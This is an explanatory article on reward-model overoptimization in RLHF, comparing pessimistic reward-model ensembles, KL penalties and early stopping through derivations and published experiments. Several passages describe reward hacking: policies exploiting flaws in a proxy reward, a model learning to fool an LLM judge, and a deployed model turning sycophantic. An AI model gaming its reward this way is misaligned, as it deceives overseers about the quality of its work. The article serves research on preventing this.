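# How pessimistic reward-model ensembles interact with KL penalties and early stopping

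## Reward models, overoptimization and three ways to limit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to maximize a reward that a second model has learned from human judgements. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is good or an answer helpful. Because the learned reward only approximates those judgements, a language model trained hard enough on it can keep raising its score while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

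Developers commonly limit overoptimization in three ways. They can score each answer with several reward models and trust the low scores (a pessimistic ensemble), penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point (a KL penalty), or stop the optimization early. All three address the same failure, which raises the question of whether someone who uses one still needs the others. One plausible answer is that the KL penalty and early stopping mainly limit how far the model moves, while pessimism changes the direction in which it moves.

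### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the response that a person preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a preference depends on the gap between two scores:

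P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the labels people gave.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and two separately trained reward models have no common zero until someone sets one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The choice of zero is a minor detail with one reward model, but it matters when taking the lowest of five models' scores.

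The language model being trained is called the policy, and the fixed model it starts from is the reference policy. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected while lowering the probability of the others. To keep the policy's steps small, PPO clips each update, which removes the incentive to push a response's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction.

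Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. A larger n means stronger optimization.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization with an early version of their reward model. They used PPO to train policies against it to varying degrees, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and then the summaries got worse. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

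The reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and its scores outside that range were unreliable. For posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, the group's 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a summary higher about two times out of three when "What should I do?" was added to the end. This flaw does little harm while few summaries end that way, but optimization selects for whatever scores well, including endings like this one.

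Faulty rewards have also affected deployed models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably contributed to a model so eager to please that the company withdrew it within days. Offline evaluations and tests with users had looked good. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a spreading habit of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That reward favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the audited datasets, and the habit later appeared in answers outside that personality. Both accounts are evidence that reward errors get into deployed models, but neither measures quality against the amount of optimization, so they don't establish that quality rose and then fell as optimization increased.

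Measuring the rise and fall with people is expensive because every point on the curve needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward counts as true quality by definition, so they could measure true quality at any point in a run. The gold-reward curve plots this reward against the policy's distance from the reference policy. It typically climbs to a peak and then declines while the proxy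 reward keeps rising.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) applied pessimistic ensembles to overoptimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the same setup, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxy models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree with one another about that often.

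This setup treats the gold model's judgments as correct even where they misrepresent human preferences, so errors that the gold model shares with every proxy don't show up in the results. These experiments can show how well a method copes with the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but they don't measure the gap between the large model and people.

### Measuring distance

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses lies from the reference policy's. For a prompt x it is

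KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with the sum running over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that only two responses are possible and that the reference policy gives each half the time. If training shifts the split to 90/10, the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If instead the reference policy gives one of the responses only 1% of the time and training raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 1.61 nats. The probabilities moved by a similar amount in both cases (40 and 49 percentage points), but promoting a response that the reference policy almost never gives produces over four times the divergence. Reward models have often had the least training on such responses.

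For best-of-n there is a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It gives 1.20 nats for n = 8, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.24 for n = 512. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats, so large distances require many samples. Coste and colleagues had to draw 12,500 responses per prompt to reach 8.4 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. In the example with two equally likely responses, best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include the same one twice, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of free text but not for yes-or-no answers.

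KL distances are also not comparable across optimizers. Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policies ended up between 1.8 and 19 nats from their starting models, and Coste and colleagues plot PPO runs out to 150 nats. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold score. A peak at 10 nats is therefore informative only if the optimizer is also reported.

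### The three defences

A KL penalty reduces the reward according to how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. The policy trains on r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. PPO's clipping limits only the distance from the last version of the policy, so many small steps can still take the policy far from the reference. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain the policy in RLHF as of 2026, although developers who train reasoning models on automatically checkable answers often switch it off.

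Early stopping ends the optimization before the proxy reward reaches its maximum. In PPO, this means halting after some number of steps or at some KL divergence; in best-of-n, it means choosing a smaller n. It requires no change to the reward. The right stopping point is hard to identify because the proxy reward is still rising there. Finding it requires another signal, such as human comparisons of responses from several saved versions of the policy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way as early stopping.

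A pessimistic ensemble changes the score itself. Developers train several reward models for the same task and, where the models disagree, score a response below their average, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance. Coste and colleagues normally used five models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Developers hope that an accidental error in one model will show up as disagreement. Two of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models show how this can work and where it fails, although they differed in size and so were not a typical ensemble. The smaller one favoured the stray "What should I do?", while the larger one scored the original summary higher about three times in four, so a cautious combination of the two could have caught the quirk. Both, however, undervalued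 edits that improved a summary by shortening it. People preferred such edits 76% of the time, but the models scored them higher only 64% and 66% of the time. Pessimism cannot correct a shared error, which all the models make in the same direction, because it produces no disagreement.

A KL penalty and early stopping limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, while a pessimistic score can change which responses it moves toward. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. Under a KL penalty, the fully optimized policy gives the higher-scoring response more often for any value of β, which affects only the size of the difference. Early stopping also leaves the scores unchanged. A pessimistic score can reverse the ranking of the two responses.

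### What would count as a substitute

Two methods are substitutes if one makes the other unnecessary, and complements if using both beats the best tuned use of either alone. To find out which, an experimenter has to test a single reward model and a pessimistic ensemble at several values of β, including zero, tune the other settings of each, and compare the best gold rewards. The numbers below are invented to show how such a comparison can go wrong.

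| Gold reward | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A test at only β = 0.01 would show the ensemble winning by 0.3. At β = 0.1 it loses by 0.2, and at β = 1 it makes no difference, because neither policy has moved far enough for the reward to matter. With each row tuned, both reach 0.8, so the ensemble adds nothing to a well-chosen penalty. If the 0.8 in the lower row were 1.0, the methods would be complements, since the combination would beat both the tuned penalty alone (0.8) and the ensemble alone (0.7). A combined search includes each method alone as a special case, so it can hardly do worse than either, and its lead matters only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

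The best β differs between methods. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments with noisy labels, the β that gave the best final gold reward was 0.1 for the plain average of the ensemble and 0.01 for a single reward model and for both pessimistic rules. Such a difference can come partly from the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so if a scoring rule squeezes the scores together, the same β imposes a stronger penalty relative to the reward.

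Early stopping makes it important whether methods are compared by their final or their peak gold reward. Coste and colleagues mainly compare the gold reward at the end of a fixed budget, 3,000 PPO steps in most runs or 12,500 samples. This favours any method that prevents the late decline, even if its peak is no higher. Comparing peaks has the opposite fault, because it assumes that each run stops at exactly the best point, which nobody could ensure without access to the gold reward. Showing that pessimism replaces early stopping requires comparing final rewards, while showing that it achieves something early stopping cannot requires comparing peaks.

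The pessimistic ensemble should also be compared with the plain average of the same five reward models, using the β that works best for that average. Averaging alone cancels some of the models' random errors, so this is a stricter baseline than a single reward model, which would make that gain look like an effect of pessimism.

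## What a KL penalty does and when it amounts to stopping early

For any reward and any KL penalty coefficient β, an exact formula gives the policy that best trades off reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. With an idealized optimizer, the same formula gives the policy reached at any point in training without a penalty, so a KL penalty and early stopping lead to the same policies. PPO on a neural network differs from that optimizer, and experiments give conflicting results on how closely its behavior matches.

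### The best policy under a penalty

For one prompt, the penalized objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the task into minimizing Σ π(y) · (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β). Lambert solves this by introducing the constant Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) and the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With these definitions, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

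The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results to sum to one. A one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response. A response that the reference policy never gives has zero probability at any β.

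No other policy at the same KL divergence has a higher average proxy reward than π*, because such a policy would also score higher on the penalized objective. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats the penalty as equivalent to a limit on KL, and points out the weakness that the policy still maximizes a flawed proxy, though within a smaller region.

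In an invented example, the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 60% of the time, a better answer 39% of the time, and an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model 1% of the time. These answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and gold rewards of 0, 1 and −2.

| β | 1/β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0 |
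| 2 | 0.5 | 47% | 51% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1% | 41% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.74 | 2.31 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises and then collapses. A well-chosen β avoids the collapse, but training with any β above zero still makes the exploit more likely, relative to the better answer, than it was under the reference policy.

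### Why stopping at time t equals a penalty of 1/t

We can also remove the penalty and train step by step. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the change in the model's parameters, whereas natural-gradient ascent measures it by the change in the policy's probabilities. When the policy is a table with one adjustable entry per response, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the natural-gradient step as multiplying each probability by exp(step size × value) and renormalizing, which is also known as exponentiated-gradient ascent.

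If a whole response counts as one action, its value is its reward, which stays the same as the policy changes. After k steps of size η from the reference policy, the accumulated factor is therefore exp(kη · r(y)). If t = kη is the elapsed training time, this matches the formula for π* when t = 1/β. Each row of the table above thus describes both the optimum under a penalty β and the policy that unpenalized training reaches at time 1/β. Stopping unpenalized training at t = 1 gives the same share of better answers (61%) and the same gold reward as training to convergence with β = 1.

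Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved a more general version that covers problems with many successive decisions. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the natural-gradient policy at time t is exactly the optimum under a penalty of β = 1/t. For a table of responses, this holds because the log-odds between two responses change at a constant rate equal to their difference in reward. By time t they have shifted by t times that difference, and the penalized optimum shifts them by 1/β times the same difference.

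Using both methods at once adds nothing in this setting. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the penalty's own effect under natural-gradient training for two classes of responses, good and bad: it pulls their log-odds back toward the reference at a rate of β times the current gap. Adding the push from a reward difference Δr gives

gap after time t = Δr · (1 − e^(−βt)) / β.

An unpenalized run reaches this same gap at the earlier time (1 − e^(−βt))/β. With β = 0.5, for example, a penalized run at time 2 has only reached the policy that an unpenalized run reaches at time 1.26, and it will never get past the one that the unpenalized run reaches at time 2. The penalty slows the policy down and eventually halts it, but early stopping could also have produced every policy along the way. The two methods are therefore interchangeable for a table of responses with an exact optimizer. Optimizing a different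 score, such as a pessimistic one, produces a different sequence of policies.

### Why PPO need not follow the same path

The equivalence depends on using the natural gradient and fails with an ordinary one. Suppose the policy gives each response its own adjustable score (a logit) and converts these scores into probabilities. An ordinary gradient step raises a logit in proportion to the response's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start of the example, this product is 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.23 for the better answer and 0.01 × 1.59 = 0.016 for the exploit. At first, the exploit's probability therefore falls relative to the better answer's, even though its proxy reward is higher.

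Stopping this run early gives a policy that no β can produce, because every β raises the exploit's probability relative to the better answer's. The same optimizer still converges to π* when run with a penalty, since the optimum depends only on the objective. The path it takes to get there also depends on the optimizer.

In a neural network, responses also share weights, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. The exact update adjusts every response, while PPO learns only from those it samples, so a rare exploit can go unsampled for a long time before it spreads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer of the penalized objective, with several interacting parts that can each go wrong.

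In practice, the penalty is also an approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations commonly apply it to each token of a response as a difference in log-probability, then add the reward model's score at the end. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that differentiating such a log-ratio on fixed samples does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. Two implementations with the same β can therefore apply different penalties.

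PPO's clipping also makes the distance from the reference policy grow much more slowly, so a run with β = 0 is still restrained. Gao and colleagues describe clipping as an implicit penalty on the size of each step, but it is not a hard limit. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies to pick out solar-cell materials. In its experiments, PPO and a variant of it changed the policy by 0.03 to 0.37 nats, while TRPO, an older algorithm that enforces a limit on each update, stayed below its target of 0.01.

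Some programs also call a limit on step size a KL penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from the policy that generated the current batch. Its experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Without the penalty, training collapsed when the reward was sparse. This shows that small steps help, but it isn't evidence about whether staying near a fixed reference policy does.

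### Gao and colleagues' sweep of penalties

The claim that a KL penalty works like early stopping in practice comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of the penalty coefficient β, and measured the proxy and gold rewards as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, but levelled off under the larger penalties. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, not on β. A penalized run therefore followed the same gold-reward curve as an unpenalized one and settled at an earlier point, which is why the researchers called the effect akin to early stopping.

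At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. Because of this, the group set β to zero in all its other reinforcement learning experiments. It could not explain why PPO's implicit limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

This result is weaker than the equivalence in the table. If all the runs had passed through the same policies, their proxy rewards would have matched too. Penalized and unpenalized PPO evidently produced different policies at the same KL distance, and these had equal gold reward, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee such a match. Plausibly, the penalty discouraged changes that increased KL without raising the proxy reward, and the extra proxy reward gained this way did not increase gold reward.

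Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), which they mostly left at PPO's defaults. The sweep also covered only one policy size and one reward model size.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports a sweep over β in which human raters gave poor ratings at β = 0 and β = 2 and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. If the raters saw only the final model from each run, as is usual, the result shows that β matters when the length of training is fixed, but it does not show that a penalty beats stopping at the right time.

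### One run or many

There are two ways to plot reward against KL divergence. One is to save the policy at intervals during a single run and plot a point for each saved version, tracing that run's path. The other is to train a separate policy to convergence at each of several values of β and plot only the final policies. Gao and colleagues compared paths, whereas the formula for π* describes converged policies.

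For natural-gradient training of a tabular policy, a KL penalty and early stopping give the same curve. In other settings they can differ, because the training path depends on the learning rate, the clipping and the samples, while a fully converged endpoint does not. In the idealized case, the KL divergence of a penalized run rises steadily toward its final value. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instead found that in standard RLHF the policy moved too far from the reference policy, then came partway back as training converged. A rule that stops at a chosen KL divergence could end such a run too soon. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also plots saved policies whose KL divergence sometimes decreases, and warns against treating the horizontal axis as a validated KL budget.

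The runs behind an endpoint curve may not have converged. In the idealized case, a penalized run covers 95% of the way to its final log-odds by time 3/β, so β = 0.01 needs ten times as much training as β = 0.1. If every run gets the same number of steps, runs with a large β may reach their optimum while runs with a small β are still on their way, and the curve then mixes endpoints with points along paths. The points can also be noisy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient and plotted the end of each run for PPO and a rival algorithm, and most of the difference between the two curves appeared to be noise.

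### Results that contradict the equivalence

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and replaced the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. Each converged stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so k stages have the same optimum as a single run with penalty β/k and the original reference. If only the optimum mattered, five stages at β = 0.3 should match one long run at β = 0.06.

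The proxy rewards roughly matched after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed penalty the group tried reached the same gold reward. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference, as judged by the gold model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets gave no gain (82.0% against 82.5%).

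The two procedures share an optimum, so a gap in gold reward means that at least one of them had not reached it. The group explains the gap by arguing that continued training after the proxy reward levels off moves the policy into a flatter region, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the score and the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the cause, the gold reward depended on the path the policy took during training.

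In a second experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes to follow instructions, with and without a KL penalty, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano compared the models' answers with reference answers.

| Model size | Before RLHF | Early stopping alone | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
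| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If the penalty only stopped the policy earlier, the last two columns should be about equal. They differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, which suggests that the two methods can complement each other. The evidence is not conclusive, because the penalized runs benefited from a search over several values of β, and an unpenalized run may pass its best point between two evaluations. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the middle size, with new starting policies and reward models, the win rate with a penalty also varied widely, from 25.1% to 38.5%.

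Other work challenges the idea that the KL divergence determines the gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several sizes with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of responses on which the reward model is reliable. The gold reward dropped at a fairly small KL divergence under the KL penalties but stayed high to a much larger one under the alternative. This leaves open whether a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping, but it shows that policies with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in quality, depending on how they changed from the initial policy.

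*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a better trade-off between reward and KL when the penalty pulls toward a mixture of the current and initial policies. This comparison is harder to interpret because the KL the paper plots for the new method is a mixture of two distances.

These results suggest that Gao and colleagues' finding is specific to their setup. Any test of a KL penalty still needs early stopping as a baseline, but early stopping may not do as well as the penalty.

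### Where developers still use the penalty

In 2026, whether developers use a KL penalty depends mainly on the kind of reward. RLHF with a learned reward model still typically includes one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models whose developers removed it, because training runs became longer and because rewards that check an answer are less prone to overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo, but note that Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilize training.

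Their own experiments on school mathematics fit this division. When a rule checked the answers, a penalty lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to one with 1.5 billion. When another language model judged the answers, the larger model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5% instead.

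A reward that only marks responses right or wrong also restrains the policy in a way that a graded score does not, because once every response is correct, moving further can't increase the reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, under suitable conditions, training on such a reward converges to the fully successful policy closest in KL to the starting point. If the reference policy solves a problem 25% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it makes each correct response four times as likely, and its KL divergence from the reference is only 1.39 nats.

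Dropping the KL penalty doesn't remove the need to stop. *AGPO* (2026) compared β = 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems and found that β = 0 worked slightly better, with 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% of first attempts correct on the MATH benchmark, respectively. But performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

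## How an ensemble lowers uncertain rewards, and how the KL coefficient enters

How much a pessimistic ensemble changes the reward depends on the rule that combines the scores, whether the reward models share a zero point, and how much the models differ. Some rules also have a strength setting, which developers usually tune separately from the KL penalty. A 2026 derivation instead calculates this setting from the penalty coefficient β, so β controls both how far the policy moves and in which direction.

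### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose K reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_K, with mean m and variance v = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − m)². In an invented example, five models give response A the scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and response B the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. Four models score B about 2 points higher than A, and the fifth scores it 3 points lower. The variance is 0.004 for A and 4 for B.

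| Rule | Formula | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 1.00 | 2.00 | B |
| Worst-case | min rᵢ | 0.90 | −2.00 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | m − λv | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | m − λv | 1.00 | 0.00 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | m − √v | 0.94 | 0.00 | A |

The mean rule is not pessimistic. As Coste and colleagues point out, a single model that badly overestimates a response can still raise the mean, and the policy can exploit that model. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response. It has no setting to tune, but it uses only the lowest score, so B would get −2 whether the other four models gave it 3 or −1.9.

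The variance penalty uses all the scores, and λ sets its strength. In the example, B falls below A once λ exceeds about 0.25. The rule penalizes disagreement in either direction, so an unusually high score also increases the penalty. If the fifth model gave B a score of 8 instead of −2, the mean would be 4 and the variance still 4. With λ = 0.5, the combined score would then be 2, although no model scored B below 3.

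In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtracted the standard deviation instead. Doubling every score doubles the mean, the minimum and the standard deviation, but it quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved in the variance penalty to keep the same ranking. The same λ in that penalty can therefore be mild with one set of reward models and harsh with another.

Other rules fall between the mean and the minimum. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with five output heads that each produce a score and an uncertainty estimate. They combined the most confident head's score with the lowest of the five scores, and weights of 0.4 to 0.6 on each generally worked best. Their formal objective takes the worst reward function for the policy as a whole, which is less strict than taking the lowest score for each response.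 For example, if one model scores two responses 3 and −1 and another scores them −1 and 3, the lowest score for each response is −1, but a policy that gives both equally often averages 1 under either model.

### Giving the scores a common zero

Most of these rules require the models' scores to have a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not set. The offset between two models can differ from prompt to prompt, so shifting all of a model's scores by a constant, as Stiennon and colleagues did, cannot remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such offsets make the minimum and the median meaningless.

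If one model scores responses P and Q as 1 and 0, and another scores them as 0 and 1, the lowest score for each response is 0, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores become 1 and 0, and the rule follows the first model alone. Subtracting 5 would make the rule follow the second model alone. Large offsets between models can therefore make an ensemble act like a single, arbitrarily chosen reward model.

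The variance penalty has a similar problem. Before the shift, P and Q both have a variance of 0.25. Adding 5 to the second model's scores raises P's variance to 4 and Q's to 9, so the rule penalizes Q more heavily for no good reason. The mean rule is unaffected because the shift raises both averages equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero by adding a term to the training loss for each pair:

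−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and η is a small weight (0.01 in the paper). The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the second depends only on their sum. Scores of 6 and 4 give the same first term as scores of 1 and −1, because the gap is 2 in both cases, but only 1 and −1 make the second term zero. A score of zero therefore marks roughly the midpoint of the compared responses for that prompt, and models trained on the same pairs share this zero point.

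*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure reward uncertainty, uses the same term and warns that developers often overlook this step and that skipping it can leave the standard deviation far too large. The problem does not arise when each response in the training data has its own label, so Eisenstein and colleagues needed no adjustment to combine models that judge whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Yan and colleagues used a squared-error loss, partly to keep the scoring ranges of their five heads consistent.

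Reward models with a common zero can still differ in scale. A more confident model spreads its scores more widely, which gives it more influence on both the minimum and the variance. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed this difference in scale in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, and they subtract the average uncertainty of all earlier samples from each response's uncertainty before applying the penalty. This keeps the penalty centred during training but does not equalize the models' influence.

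### Choosing models that disagree

A pessimistic rule can lower a reward only when the ensemble members disagree, so the members have to make different errors. Coste and colleagues varied them by fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times with different random seeds, which takes the least compute. Starting from models that also had different seeds during pretraining takes more.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the two designs. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different seed for each model to set its initial weights and its sample of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They grouped these into ensembles of five, some with members that shared a pretraining run and others with members from different runs.

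On ordinary validation data the reward models looked almost interchangeable. The 25 largest ones for summarizing Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared when each model had to pick the best of several summaries:

| Summaries to choose from | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
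| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

Models that share a pretraining run also tend to overrate the same summaries. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave that summary an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed is therefore likely to understate the uncertainty about the responses that optimization selects. Picking the best of 64 summaries by mean ensemble score gave a win rate against the starting policy of 90.0% when the pretraining seed varied and 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seed varied. A single reward model gave 85.3%. Neither type of ensemble reveals errors that all its members share.

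Few developers can afford to pretrain five models, so other researchers have tried to increase diversity during fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues trained five low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to a frozen language model. Ordinary adapters were too similar, so they added a training term that favours adapters whose weight matrices point in different directions. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence and after that was little help in telling good responses from overoptimized ones. With the diversity term, it rose more gradually throughout training. *RewardUQ* includes ensembles of small output networks on a frozen base model, and keeps them diverse by penalizing each network's weights for moving far from their random starting values.

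The KL penalty also affects how much the reward models disagree, even when β does not appear in the scoring rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less on how to rank a policy's responses as training progressed, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. A strong penalty keeps the policy among responses that the models rank similarly, so a pessimistic rule has little to correct.

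### Deriving the penalty from an adversary

The rules in the table above are heuristics, and they don't determine the right value of λ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all but the standard-deviation rule from a single formula. The formula describes a hypothetical adversary who weights the reward models to make the response's score as low as possible. The weights start out equal, at 1/K each, and the adversary is penalized for changing them.

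If the adversary chooses the weights q₁, …, q_K, the effective reward is the lowest attainable value of

Σ qᵢ · rᵢ + α · Σ qᵢ · log(K · qᵢ).

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new weights from equal weights, and α is its coefficient. This divergence measures a change in how much we trust each reward model, while the one in the KL penalty measures a change in how often the policy gives each response.

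The solution mirrors the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, except that a higher score now means a smaller weight:

qᵢ ∝ exp(−rᵢ/α)

Substituting these weights back gives the effective reward

−α · log E[exp(−r/α)],

where E is the plain average over the reward models, or over a full probability distribution of rewards if one is available. In mathematical finance this expression is the entropic risk measure. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes the same equivalence between attitudes to risk and worst cases with a KL price.

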